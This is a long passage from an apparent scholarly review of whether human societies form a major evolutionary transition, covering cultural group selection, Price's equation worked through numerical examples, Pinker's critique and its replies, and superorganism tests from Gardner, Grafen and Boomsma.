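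A person gives up a third as much by contributing to the institution as by being honest, and others are three times as likely to see the contribution. The institution spends the contributions on monitoring and on penalties for cheats. When each unit contributed produced three units of incentives, some honesty survived even above 0.75, more than three times the old limit. When each unit produced only a third of a unit, the institution made little difference.

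The result depends on people being patient enough to give something up now for a reputation they will use later. The model also leaves out some familiar ways for institutions to fail, since everyone has equal power and nobody can turn the penalties to their own advantage. Still, it is useful to critics of group selection because it shows that an institution can survive on its members' concern for their own reputations, without any competition between groups.

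### Where good rules come from

Incentives can also support bad rules. If everyone punishes people who wear the wrong hat, people benefit from wearing the right one, and may benefit from punishing too. As Boyd and Richerson put it in the title of a 1992 article, punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". The folk theorem likewise allows infinitely many stable arrangements, many of which leave people hardly better off than they would be with none. So even if incentives explain why a rule lasts, we still need to explain why so many societies have useful ones. Supporters of cultural group selection answer that groups with worse rules lost out to groups with better ones.

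Powers and colleagues answer that people discuss and choose their own rules. In experiments, groups whose members could discuss a plan and pick their own system of penalties came close to the best possible result. In parts of Spain, assemblies of farmers have set the rules for sharing irrigation water for a thousand years. Powers and colleagues complain that researchers studying cultural evolution have mostly ignored such bargaining, and so have concluded that rules change only through slow competition between groups. They also doubt that people conform as blindly as some of these theories require. Children help others unconditionally by age two, but by three they start to consider how a partner has treated them.

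Bargaining explains some good rules, but it gets harder as groups grow, and powerful people can turn it to their advantage. Powers and colleagues think leaders did this after farming spread, when control of food surpluses let them write rules that favoured themselves. People may still obey such rules out of self-interest, if only because resisting or leaving would leave them worse off. Individual incentives can therefore explain obedience to a despot as easily as cooperation among equals.

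Groups still play a part in the theory. To support it, Powers and colleagues cite a model in which some groups find rules that make irrigation work. Those groups grow larger and send out more migrants, who take the rules to other groups. This is cultural group selection in the ordinary sense, even though nobody has to sacrifice anything for the group. The remaining disagreement is about whether people who follow and enforce the rules typically end up worse off. If they do, something like selection between groups has to make up for the loss. Otherwise, competition between groups may still help good rules spread, but it isn't needed to explain why people follow them.

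### A transition without sacrifice

Powers and colleagues explain cooperation by its benefits to individuals, but they still regard large-scale society as a major transition. They divide it into four smaller ones: the start of hunting and gathering, the origin of language perhaps 500,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago, and the first states about 4,000 years ago. People went from producing most of what they needed to relying on strangers for nearly all of it. Powers and colleagues compare language to the form of inheritance that lets a body's cells specialize, since both make a division of labour possible.

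Other work also combines self-interest with a transition. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* describes selfish agents who can change the rules of their game, and proposes this as a mechanism for major transitions in human evolution. In *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik apply the theory of repeated games to five kinds of society, from mobile foragers to liberal democracies.

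This is consistent, because why the members of a group cooperate is a separate question from whether the group has become a new individual. West and colleagues' conditions for a transition do not include self-sacrifice. Nejad Kourki describes the question behind the theory as how higher-level entities emerge from their constituent units. A critic who showed that every taxpayer and judge benefits overall from cooperating would not have answered that question.

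But the critic would have weakened Wilson's version, because Wilson would then need evidence other than cooperation itself that groups differed enough, and competed hard enough, for selection between them to prevail.

The transition that Powers and colleagues defend is also closer to the broad sense than the narrow one. It consists of a new system of inheritance, more specialization and more levels of organization, none of which requires people's reproductive interests to coincide. Their examples suggest that these interests remain far apart, because villagers hire detectives to police one another. Policing can bring interests together if it leaves members no way to gain at each other's expense. But a fine for taking too much wood leaves families free to compete in many other ways, including how many children they raise.

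## Whether group selection among humans is a mechanism or a metaphor

Pinker makes two charges against group selection. The first is that where the idea works, it only restates kin selection, which is natural selection through an individual's effects on itself and its relatives. The second is that the idea is only a metaphor when people apply it to tribes, religions and empires, because nothing happening there deserves to be called natural selection. Both charges can be right only if they concern different versions of the idea, because a restatement of kin selection still describes real natural selection. The first is mainly a problem for genetic theories such as Wilson's, and the second for cultural ones.

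### One example, worked two ways

Suppose there are two groups of ten people, with eight cooperators in one and two in the other. If nobody cooperated, everyone would have 10 offspring. Each cooperator gives up 1 offspring and adds 5 to her group's total, shared equally among all ten members, including her. Offspring behave like their parents.

In the first group, the eight cooperators add 40 offspring, or 4 for each member. A cooperator there leaves 10 + 4 − 1 = 13, and a non-cooperator leaves 14. The same sums for the other group give these results:

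| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Total offspring | 132 | 108 | 240 |
| Cooperators among parents | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators among offspring | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Like the helpers in Wilson's example, cooperators lose ground in both groups but gain overall. An equation that George Price published in 1970 accounts for this. Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, gives the version that separates what happens between groups from what happens within them:

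Δ*p* = Cov(*W*, *P*) + average of Cov(*w*, *p*) within groups

Δ*p* is the change in the share of cooperators. *W* is a group's average fitness, and *P* is its share of cooperators. An individual's fitness is *w*, and *p* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else. Fitnesses are relative to the population average, which is 12 here. A covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together.

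The groups average 13.2 and 10.8 offspring per member, so their relative fitnesses are 1.1 and 0.9. Each group is 0.1 from the average in fitness and 0.3 from the average in its share of cooperators, so the covariance between groups is 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.030. Within each group, a cooperator leaves one fewer offspring than a non-cooperator, a relative fitness difference of −1/12. Multiplying this by the variance within a group, 0.8 × 0.2, gives −0.013. The two parts add up to +0.017, the rise in the cooperators' share from 50 to 51.7 per cent.

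To use Hamilton's rule instead, we need a figure for relatedness. Queller explained how to calculate it in his reply to Pinker, which is partly reprinted in *The debate about cultural selection* (2018). An individual's relatedness to her group, counting herself as a member, is the share of the total genetic variance that lies between groups. In the example, the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so *r* = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *rb* − *c* is 0.8, which is positive, so cooperation spreads. Multiplying 0.8 by the total variance and dividing by the average fitness of 12 gives +0.017 again.

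Algebra shows why the answers match. Let *V*<sub>b</sub> be the variance between groups, *V*<sub>w</sub> the variance within them, and *V* the total. If we leave out the division by 12, the part between groups is (*b* − *c*)*V*<sub>b</sub> and the part within them is −*cV*<sub>w</sub>. They add up to *bV*<sub>b</sub> − *cV*, which is *V*(*rb* − *c*).

The two methods also give the same result when cooperation fails. If the groups had six and four cooperators instead of eight and two, relatedness would be only 0.04 and the share of cooperators would fall to 48.3 per cent. Cooperation spreads in the original example because most of the cooperators are in one group. They might be there because they are family or because they sought each other out.

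### What the equivalence settles

Hamilton at first thought he had explained altruism without group selection. According to Wilson's essay *Clash of Paradigms* (ProSocial World, 2012), Price's equation changed Hamilton's mind, and he described the equivalence between his explanation and group selection in a 1975 paper. Most specialists now accept this equivalence, at least for the simpler models.

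If the two methods are equivalent, a critic can't refute group selection by showing that kin selection explains the same behaviour. Wilson also can't use the equivalence to show that kinship was unimportant among early humans, since a positive figure for selection between groups may result from the groups having been families.

The remaining redundancy charge is about usefulness. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in his reply to Pinker, wrote that group selection models are either equivalent to kin selection and harder to work with, or too vague to analyse. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compared choosing between the two approaches to choosing coordinates for tracking a satellite. Measuring its position from the centre of the earth or from a passing meteor would give the same correct orbit, but using the meteor would make the work much harder. Henrich thinks that dividing selection into between-group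 and within-group parts is the easier method for some problems.

He gives an example of what people miss when they think about only one group. An animal has eaten half of her food and is full. She can leave the rest to a random member of her group or let it rot. She loses nothing by sharing, but the other animal gains relative to her, so in a population with only one group, natural selection favours letting the food rot. With many groups, selection often favours some sharing, because groups that waste less do better.

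Pinker has a different worry, that modellers create group selection by definition when they stipulate that whatever an individual gains from her group's success does not count as individual fitness. In the worked example, cooperators average 12.4 offspring and non-cooperators 11.6, so one could say that cooperators are fitter. Wilson calls this the averaging fallacy and, in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), accuses Pinker of committing it in much of his essay. The averages show that cooperation spreads, but not that cooperators have fewer offspring than non-cooperators within every group.

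Both sides have the numbers right but disagree about what to call self-interest. Suppose each cooperator added 15 offspring to her group instead of 5. She would get 1.5 back for the 1 she gave up, so a biologist who follows Hamilton would call her behaviour self-interested. Wilson would still call it altruism, because the other members get their 1.5 without giving anything up and end up ahead of her. The disagreement matters for humans because much of the cooperation that reciprocity and institutions explain may be of this kind, with everyone better off but some people more so than others.

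In *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, a reply that mostly supports Pinker, Tooby (2012) separates such cases from harder ones. He imagines a lottery in which a one-dollar ticket returns one dollar on average and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen. Four people with a dollar each should pool their money, since their group does better and nobody makes a sacrifice. Tooby thinks traits like this evolve much more easily than traits that put people at a disadvantage within their group. He noted that researchers had not yet established a clear human example of a genetic trait that is disadvantageous within groups but spreads because of differences between them.

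### What it leaves open

We cannot tell from the arithmetic what caused the differences between groups. Gardner illustrates this with an example about livers, which fits the numbers above. Suppose nobody cooperates, but a healthy liver gives its owner 4 extra offspring. Eight members of one group have healthy livers, and two members of the other do. The groups again produce 132 and 108 offspring, and the part of selection between groups is again +0.030, even though no member's liver affects anyone else.

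Another method, contextual analysis, avoids this. It separates the effect of an individual's own trait from the effect of the group's average, and for livers the second effect is zero. But it can also indicate group selection when every group produces the same number of offspring, which seems just as odd. Gardner recommends using whichever method suits the question. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura 2026), a review of 94 studies, also points out that the terms of Price's equation do not by themselves identify the level at which selection acts. Someone who finds that cooperative bands outgrew others still has to show that cooperation was the reason.

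The equations can also be hard to interpret when the effects of cooperation don't simply add up. In the worked example, a cooperator adds 5 whatever the others do. But if a well gives no water until six people have dug, the value of one person's digging depends on how many others dig. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows that Price's equation and Hamilton's rule still hold exactly in such cases, but that the quantities in them can lose their meaning. In a simulated population where fitness depended on the square of a genetic score, with no linear effect, the usual form of Price's equation balanced perfectly but gave a linear effect of 0.984 instead of 0. Van Veelen proposes a family of more general rules, with extra terms chosen to fit the case. Wilson instead thinks that kin selection becomes unwieldy or even impossible to apply in complicated cases, so the equivalence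 is only partial.

Birch would rather make "kin selection" and "group selection" mean different things again. In his *Master Class* conversation with Wilson, he objects that Wilson's definition counts two animals as a group even if they meet only once. He suggests speaking of kin selection to the extent that individuals are real genetic relatives, and of group selection to the extent that groups are stable and have clear boundaries. A process can then be high on one scale and low on the other. A walled city of strangers would be a candidate for group selection without much kin selection, and a scattered family for the reverse. This gives up the equivalence between the two, but evidence could then settle what is now a dispute about words.

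The most important distinction for anyone comparing societies to organisms is between group selection and group adaptation, meaning a trait that looks designed for the success of the group. West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011), in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans*, attribute some misunderstandings about natural selection to the lack of contact between biologists and social scientists. Gardner describes a mistake that biologists themselves made. In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that selection between groups would prevail over selection within them and produce behaviour that was best for the group. Gardner replies that selection between groups is everywhere, but turns a group into an adapted unit only when selection within it has almost disappeared.

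In *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, Clarke compares this standard, which Gardner developed with Alan Grafen, with a less demanding one from Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober and Wilson count a trait as a group adaptation if selection between groups was stronger than selection within them. Cooperation in the worked example would meet their standard, because selection between groups was more than twice as strong, but it would fail Gardner and Grafen's because selection within groups still worked against it.

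The choice of standard affects how each side sees punishment and other controls on cheating. Sober and Wilson regard these controls as group adaptations, which can evolve while group members still compete. Gardner and Grafen think a group can have no adaptations until such controls are in place. Mathematical equivalence cannot settle this, since both sides accept the same figures. But a transition in individuality is supposed to produce something like an organism, with parts that serve a common purpose, and Gardner and Grafen's standard is closer to that. Wilson could therefore be right about group selection in early humans without having shown that their groups became superorganisms.

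### Tyres, telephones and the Roman Empire

Pinker's argument that group selection is a metaphor starts from what makes natural selection special. It explains how things can look designed when nobody designed them. Genes copy themselves with occasional random errors, and the errors that help with copying accumulate over many generations until the result looks like good engineering. Other things also compete and win, but we don't need this theory to explain their success. Steel-belted tyres replaced polyester-belted ones, and touch-tone telephones replaced dial ones, without anyone having to propose "telephone selection".

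In his essay for Edge, Pinker accepts that natural selection could in principle act on groups. For that to happen, groups would have to split or bud into new groups that inherited their traits. Changes in those traits would have to arise without regard to their effects, and groups would have to compete for their share of a population of groups. He argues that nobody who invokes group selection among humans describes such a process.

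Accounts of group selection among humans define success as size, wealth or power instead of number of copies. Monotheistic religions count as successful because they have many followers and much territory. Nobody claims that they became more numerous by splitting more often than polytheistic religions. The innovations are not blind either, since leaders and reformers work out what their group needs. And the winner is usually the original group. Rome itself took over most of the ancient world, rather than producing small copies of itself, with random changes, whose descendants eventually outnumbered other empires.

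Pinker then argues that if group selection is supposed to explain the traits of groups, such as their laws and religions, it adds nothing to what historians already say: some societies had better armies or stronger governments and expanded. If it is supposed to explain the traits of individuals, such as bravery, he considers it either unnecessary or unlikely to work. Natural selection on individuals can already explain a trait that helps a person by helping her group. A trait that reliably harms people more than it helps them and their relatives should disappear, unless groups produce new groups faster than their members have children.

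This second half of the dilemma implies that self-sacrifice should come as naturally as a taste for sugar if people evolved to serve their groups, but should usually take payment, deception or force if they evolved to serve themselves and their kin. Pinker thinks that warfare and laboratory games support the view that people evolved to serve themselves and their kin.

### What his critics answered

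More than twenty people replied to Pinker in Edge's discussion. Collins (2012), in *Labelling cultural group selection*, observes that many of them were talking about different things, which lends some support to Pinker's complaint that the term is confusing. Queller and Wilson mostly defended the mathematics. Queller, who has spent his career on kin selection, called modern group selection theory just as rigorous and described the two theories as languages for the same world. This answers the charge of redundancy well, but it doesn't settle whether group selection literally applies to a case like Rome.

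Richerson defended the cultural version on the same ground as Waring and Wood, that neighbouring groups differ more in culture than in genes. Selection requires such variation, but this does not answer Pinker's objection about copies, since tyres also differ from one another without making copies of themselves.

Boyd and the anthropologist Sarah Mathew argued that it can sometimes make sense to speak of design in groups. Anatomists explain the shape of the human pelvis by its function in walking, though hundreds of genes affect that shape and the function belongs to them as a group. People still speak of the body's functions even though some genes in a body spread at the expense of others. The same goes for termite mounds, which have cooling systems, and for beehives, where workers sometimes lay eggs and other workers destroy them. Boyd and Mathew conclude that conflict within a group does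 not rule out function in the group as a whole. But their clearest examples are bodies and insect colonies, and the dispute is about whether human societies are enough like them.

The economist Herbert Gintis thought Pinker had misdescribed what people do. In ProSocial World's *On the evolution of human morality*, he argues that people seldom sacrifice themselves for a group. Someone who joins a protest against a dictator is upholding her principles, and someone who gives back extra change may not be thinking about society at all. If Gintis is right, Pinker is looking for the wrong motive when he looks for spontaneous sacrifice on behalf of the group. But Gintis's description of people's motives is compatible with several explanations of why they evolved to hold principles that can work to their disadvantage.

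Henrich's reply is the strongest objection to the dilemma. Pinker assumes that a trait either benefits the individual, in which case we don't need group selection, or harms her. But punishment can make bad norms as stable as good ones, so individual interest can't explain why one norm is more common than another a few centuries later. If villages that fine people for neglecting the irrigation canal grow faster than villages that fine them for skipping a costly ritual, the canal norm becomes more common because of the difference between groups, and nobody has to sacrifice anything. In Price's equation, the within-group term is zero and only the between-group term remains.

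Pinker could reply that this is still just history. Henrich answers that researchers can use the models to decide what to measure. The economist Samuel Bowles, for example, modelled how altruism could spread through conflict between groups, and could work out from the model how genetically different the groups had to be, how far social norms had to even out success within them, and how often they had to fight. Peter Turchin models the rise of empires and predicts when and where they should appear. Because measurements could count against the theory, it is more than a metaphor, whether or not they end up supporting it.

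### Blind variation and exact copies

Two of Pinker's conditions are stricter than natural selection requires. One is that changes must be blind. Selection needs differences that affect success and pass to the next generation, however they arose. Henrich notes that in some of the earliest models of cultural evolution, people combine their own insight with random error and copying from others. Suppose ten villages each design a rule for sharing water, three of the rules work, and other villages copy those three. Selection determined which rules became common, even though the villagers designed them deliberately.

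Foresight leaves less for selection to explain. If villagers could reliably tell in advance which rule would work, the design would come from them, as Pinker says. So the importance of selection depends on how well people understand their institutions, which varies. Wilson describes a case, taken from a talk by Henrich, in which people seem to have understood little. In one region of New Guinea, most villages have at most 300 people, but one is five times larger and dominates its neighbours. A new religion, with rituals that keep people in contact, holds it together. There is no evidence that anyone designed the religion to make the village bigger, and if that were easy, other villages would presumably have done it too. The Spanish irrigation assemblies are closer to what Pinker describes, since farmers there discussed their rules and knew what they were for.

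Accurate copying is the other condition that is too strict. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book on cultural evolution, 19 involved traits that vary continuously and that people never copy exactly. Animal breeders use similar models for genetic traits. A cow's daughters are not copies of her, but if the daughters of high-yielding cows give more milk than average, a farmer who breeds from the best cows will increase the yield. A norm can evolve in the same way if children's behaviour resembles that of the people they learn from.

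Pinker's argument is stronger when he asks what counts as a group's success. Size can be a legitimate measure, since the first group in the worked example succeeds by producing more people without dividing into new groups. But wealth and influence matter to selection only if they lead to more people or more groups with the trait. Saying that Rome's institutions were selected also adds little to saying that Rome won, unless those institutions then spread and competed again, over enough rounds for improvements to accumulate.

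The question of what has descendants remains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a reply that Collins quotes, accepts most of what Richerson says about culture but would not call it group selection. In his view, habits of cooperating and of punishing cheats multiply, but the groups themselves do not. Martins and Nomura describe a related distinction between two kinds of model in biology. In one, researchers count individuals and treat groups as surroundings that affect how well those individuals do. In the other, they count groups, which must survive, die out or produce new groups at different rates.

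Wilson's models of cooperation do not require groups to reproduce, so Pinker's remark about Rome does not apply to them. Richerson and Henrich's version of cultural group selection can also work without group reproduction, since a practice can spread from village to village as people copy it. Waring and Wood's theory does require groups to reproduce, so Pinker's objection holds against it unless societies have descendants that inherit their traits.

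## The strict test: aligned reproductive interests and mutual dependence

Many biologists who work with inclusive fitness reject the comparison between societies and organisms whatever the explanation of human cooperation turns out to be. They ask whether people can reproduce outside their society, and whether its members' reproductive interests agree. West and colleagues give their answers in a table that covers many kinds of group, including these:

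| Group | Mutual dependence? | Negligible conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | Yes | Yes |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| *Dictyostelium* slime moulds | No | No |
| Legumes and their root bacteria | No | No |
| Vertebrates that breed cooperatively | No | No |
| Humans | No | No |

Only the groups in the first row of the table have made a major transition. The table's notes explain the entries for slime moulds and social aphids but give no specific reasons for the human entry, so we have to infer those reasons from the two conditions.

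### One society or any society

Human societies get a "no" on dependence because West and colleagues ask whether breaking up a particular group would stop its members from reproducing, as it would in a termite colony. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its citizens went on having children, though fewer of them, in fifteen separate countries. Emigrants also have children in their new countries. Hardly anyone could live alone, and people in cities rely on strangers for food, water and medicine, but the society they depend on doesn't have to be the one they were born in.

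This is a problem for Carmel's claim that people have been almost inseparable from their societies since the first city-states. A few residents of Uruk probably could not have rebuilt their city, but they could have moved to another city or a village and raised children there. Human specialization also leaves people able to reproduce, so a potter who has never farmed can still have children, unlike a termite worker.

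Modern medicine makes the case less clear, because a woman who cannot safely give birth without surgery depends on a hospital. Such cases will become more common if cultural pre-emption works as Waring and Wood suggest. But a hospital in another country would serve her just as well, so people could become extremely dependent on medicine without depending on any one nation.

The answer also depends on the size of the group. If the whole world economy collapsed, many people would die and many others might be unable to raise children. Humanity as a whole therefore comes much closer to passing the test than any country does, but it has no rival groups, so selection between groups cannot occur at that scale. An isolated band with no neighbours within reach might also pass, but only until outsiders reached it.

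The "no" on conflict is easier to defend. Suppose two unrelated farmers dig a canal that doubles both their harvests. Both are much better off, but each would do better still with more than half of the water, so they disagree about how to share it however large the harvests are. West and colleagues argue for the same reason that a greater benefit from cooperation cannot make up for low relatedness in a transition.

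### Treating a group as a single agent

In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen worked out how little conflict there must be within a group before biologists can treat it as if it were trying to maximize its own reproductive success. They borrowed a method from economics that describes an agent by the strategies open to it and the quantity it tries to maximize. Here the agent is the group, its strategy is its set of traits, and the quantity is the average number of surviving offspring its members leave.

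Anyone can describe a group in this way, but the description is useful only if it correctly predicts what natural selection will do. Gardner and Grafen therefore looked for six links between the success of groups and changes in gene frequencies:

- If every group is doing as well as it can, no gene is expected to become more or less common (link 1), and no rare new gene can spread (link 2).
- If every group is doing equally badly, existing genes are not expected to change in frequency (link 3), but at least one new gene could spread (link 4).
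- If some groups do better than others, genes spread to the extent that they are associated with group success (link 5).
- If no gene is changing in frequency and no new gene could spread, every group is doing as well as it can (link 6).

When group members differ genetically and can compete with one another, none of the six links is guaranteed. For example, in the worked example of Price's equation, everyone starts with 10 offspring, and each cooperator gives up 1 and adds 5 to the total for her group of ten. If every group has five cooperators, the groups are equally successful, so by link 3 the cooperators' share should stay at 50 per cent. But each cooperator leaves 11.5 offspring and everyone else leaves 12.5, so the share falls to about 48 per cent.

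Suppose instead that everyone in every group cooperates. Each person leaves 14 offspring, the most any group can average. A mutant who stops cooperating leaves 14.5. Link 2 fails because her gene spreads even though every group was already doing as well as it could.

In groups of clones, all six links hold. Each group consists entirely of cooperators, who leave 14 offspring each, or entirely of non-cooperators, who leave 10. No member can exploit a more cooperative one, so the genes that spread are the ones that make groups successful.

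Like clonality, full repression of competition rules out selection within a group. Gardner and Grafen use the term for groups whose members differ genetically but all have the same expected number of offspring. If the mutant's group had to share its offspring equally, each member would leave 13.6, fewer than the 14 in other groups, so her gene would decline.

However, repression guarantees only four of the links. Suppose a better way of defending the group works only if three members carry a rare gene. If one member of a clone carries it, they all do, but a carrier in a mixed group will almost always be the only one, so selection may have no chance to favour the better defence. Groups can then stay below their best indefinitely, which breaks links 4 and 6.

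Repression requires members' *expected* success to be equal, so some can still be sterile if everyone had the same chance of becoming a breeder. Gardner and Grafen conclude that sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. A clonal group can be a superorganism without any sterile members, and sterile workers can still conflict with their queen over the ratio of sons to daughters. So the lack of a sterile caste, which Carmel thought he had to explain, does not by itself disqualify human societies. The more serious problem is that people can have more children at one another's expense.

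No real group meets these conditions perfectly. Gardner and Grafen would still treat a group as an agent where selection within groups has a negligible effect, as it does for most traits of honeybee colonies. They also leave open the possibility that groups maximize some quantity other than reproductive success, just as individuals turned out to maximize inclusive fitness. Finding such a quantity might justify treating more kinds of group as agents.

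### Colonies with a breeding caste

Gardner and Grafen's model had no separate classes of breeders and workers, so it did not cover the insect colonies that biologists most often call superorganisms. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the model to colonies in which a single queen does all the breeding. All six links hold whether the colony's traits depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both.

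The queen and workers do not have to be close relatives. If the workers' genes affect the colony, relatedness only has to be above zero, because selection can act on those genes only if the queen carries some copies of them. This helps explain why some insects could evolve multiple mating after becoming eusocial.

But if workers also reproduce, or if the colony has several queens, selection within the colony returns and all six links fail. Twyman and Gardner note that researchers have found complete reproductive monopolies by a single queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. Human societies are much further from this condition than most insect colonies, because nearly everyone can become a parent. Low relatedness would matter much less if one woman in each country had all the children.

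### Closed families and open societies

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma sets a stricter test. In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, he and Gawne (2018) argue that a major transition has to be irreversible, which for insects means having a physically distinct worker caste that can never mate. They trace the word "superorganism" to Herbert Spencer, who used it in the nineteenth century to argue that human societies resemble organisms. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler later applied it to insect colonies with distinct castes, and Boomsma and Gawne think biologists should return to his usage.

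Boomsma attributes the evolution of such castes to lifetime monogamy in the parents. A female that develops into a permanent worker can't become a breeder later, so her mother's young have to remain as valuable to her as her own offspring would be. They do if her mother has one mate for life, because Hamilton's rule then reduces to *b*/*c* > 1.

Bourke sets out the rest of the argument in a review of Boomsma's work. Boomsma calls equal relatedness to siblings and offspring the necessary condition for a transition. This is sufficient if *b*/*c* also stays above 1 for many generations. Boomsma sees the same commitment in the egg and sperm that start a body, and in the two partners that formed the first eukaryotic cell.

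Such groups are closed, meaning that no new genes enter after a pair founds them. In an open society, members can mate with outsiders, and a helper may eventually replace the breeder. Boomsma argues that major transitions come only from closed groups. He places open societies in a separate domain rather than treating them as an early stage of a transition, so on his view human societies cannot be a transition that stalled.

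Human societies are open. People marry outsiders, and even the children of a faithful couple usually leave to start families. In *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution*, Boomsma describes a "major cultural transition" in humans but stresses that it was unusual, because only our ancestors already lived in complex societies when it happened. He warns against assuming that the rest of nature followed the same path.

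Researchers disagree about how necessary monogamy was. A study of the family tree of ants, bees and wasps found that all eight origins of eusociality were in species whose females mated once. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that this would be unsurprising if females in most ancestral species mated once anyway. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, revisited a mathematical analysis that had found no consistent effect of monogamy on worker sterility. They allowed for genes that make only some workers sterile, and concluded that monogamy does promote sterility.

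*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* presents a model in which eusociality can evolve even when females mate two or three times, if colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate measured in one wasp species, however, it evolved only when females mated once. Boomsma (2025) rejects another model that doesn't require monogamy, saying in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* that it describes situations that "have not occurred in nature".

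This dispute makes little difference to the human case. If a female mates equally with three males, the average relatedness among her offspring is still one third, while that of two random citizens of a large country is close to zero.

Boomsma thinks conflict resolution played almost no part in the origin of these transitions, because equal relatedness left nothing to resolve. Bourke replies that this is true of clones but not of families. Suppose a worker mates and replaces her mother as the breeder. The worker now has offspring in place of siblings, and is related to both by 0.5. But her mother has grandoffspring in place of offspring, so her relatedness to the young falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In a species without the unusual genetics of ants, bees and wasps, it falls by the same amount for the other workers, who have nieces and nephews in place of siblings. So even a strictly monogamous family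 can have a serious conflict over who breeds.

Bourke also doubts that groups had to be closed before a transition began. Workers may have gradually lost the ability to mate, closing the group in the process. Bumblebee workers, for example, still have the organ that stores sperm. If Bourke is right, open groups alone do not rule out that a species is on its way to a transition.

He suggests that as the colony grows further, each worker might have less chance of becoming the breeder and so less reason to stay able to breed. Workers would then specialize more, conflict would fall, and the colony would become more productive and grow again. Nothing similar seems to have happened in humans, since a woman in a country of a hundred million people can have children just as a woman in a band of thirty could.

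### Repression without kinship

The strongest reply in favor of counting human societies as a major transition is that unrelated people can be kept from competing. Partners can share reproductive interests without being relatives, as mitochondria and their host cells do.

Legumes get nitrogen from root bacteria that they pick up from the soil, and they give more resources to the bacteria that provide more nitrogen. This discourages cheating, but West and colleagues doubt that such sanctions can suppress competition enough for a major transition. People are more like these bacteria than like mitochondria, because they can move between societies and often cooperate to avoid penalties.

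Frank (2003) goes further in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, ranking repression of competition alongside kin selection as a major force in the history of life. His clearest example is how animals make eggs and sperm. An animal has two copies of each chromosome, and each copy normally has an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm. A gene therefore cannot gain at the expense of its counterpart, and can spread only by helping the animal have more offspring.

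Frank also shows how policing could start among individuals. In his model, members of a group compete over shared resources, and the harder they compete, the less the group produces. Without policing, they evolve to compete at a level of 1 − *r*, and the group produces a fraction *r* of what it could. Frank includes the individual herself when calculating *r*, so in a group of ten unrelated people *r* is 0.1 and the group produces a tenth of what it could.

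If policing costs an individual a fraction *c* of her fitness, it begins to spread when

*r* < 1 − *c*

With a cost of 0.3, policing spreads if relatedness is below 0.7. Policing therefore evolves among the ten strangers but not in a group of clones, who already restrain themselves and have little to gain from it. Low relatedness makes policing easier to evolve, although it makes ordinary altruism harder to evolve.

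This condition determines when policing starts, but not how far it goes. West and colleagues point out that selection will often favour incomplete policing, because each further increase may bring a smaller benefit. A transition needs almost complete repression. In Frank's model, policing can even make members compete harder if competing does them no harm. When some members are stronger or richer than others, they come to do most of the policing, partly because it uses a smaller share of what they have. A human group policed by its most powerful members might be orderly without giving everyone an equal chance to have children.

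Frank credits the biologist Richard Alexander with applying these ideas to people. Alexander argued that laws restrain competition over reproduction, and that groups with such laws did better in conflicts with other groups. One of his examples was socially imposed monogamy, which limits each man to one wife and so evens out young men's chances of reproducing. Young men compete most intensely, and the group also needs them as warriors.

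This is a better candidate for repression than a fine for stealing wood, because it acts directly on reproduction. But a couple can still marry earlier than their neighbours, have more children and leave them more land. To match the fairness of egg and sperm production, a society would have to allocate children by something like a lottery that nobody could influence.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, question whether clones are a better case than groups with full repression. They show that the answer depends on what "selection has nothing to act on" means. If we count only genes that are already present, clones do better. Suppose groups of four contain only type A, only type B, or two of each, and the mixed groups do best. A and B can stay equally common even though the groups differ in success, so link 5 fails under repression.

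If we also count neutral mutations that might arise, repression does better. Members of a clone may receive different amounts of help, and a new mutation could then become more common just by arising in a member that receives more. On this reading, equal reproductive success within every group is necessary and sufficient for the links to hold, provided a better group can arise through several mutations at once. Twyman and Gardner also suggest that repression might pass the test in full if improved groups could arrive already formed, for instance by migration.

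Both arguments support the idea that human societies could become superorganisms, because they imply that kinship is unnecessary in principle. But removing the kinship requirement doesn't make the test much easier to pass, since members would still need equal reproductive success.

Okasha and Paternotte raise another problem with Gardner and Grafen's test, drawing on the biologist George Williams's distinction between a herd of fast deer and a fast herd. Each deer may have evolved speed for its own benefit. Similarly, a clone of aphids that never interact could pass the test even though none of its traits evolved to help the group. Okasha and Paternotte therefore also require that equal reproductive success come from something that holds competition in check. Human societies, by contrast, have courts, police and a great deal of organization, but these do not equalize reproductive success.

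All of these tests count biological offspring, and West and colleagues list cultural evolution in humans among the cases to which the idea of a group as a maximizing agent has yet to be applied. Counting cultural reproduction might give a different answer for a group such as a celibate religious order. Its members have no children, so they cannot compete to have more than one another, and the order lasts only if it recruits. It has no genetic reproductive success to maximize, yet some orders have lasted for centuries and founded new houses with the same rules. Waring and Wood could reasonably say that biological offspring are the wrong measure for such a group, but they would then have to say what counts as a society's offspring.

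## Whether human societies are the kind of thing that can become individuals

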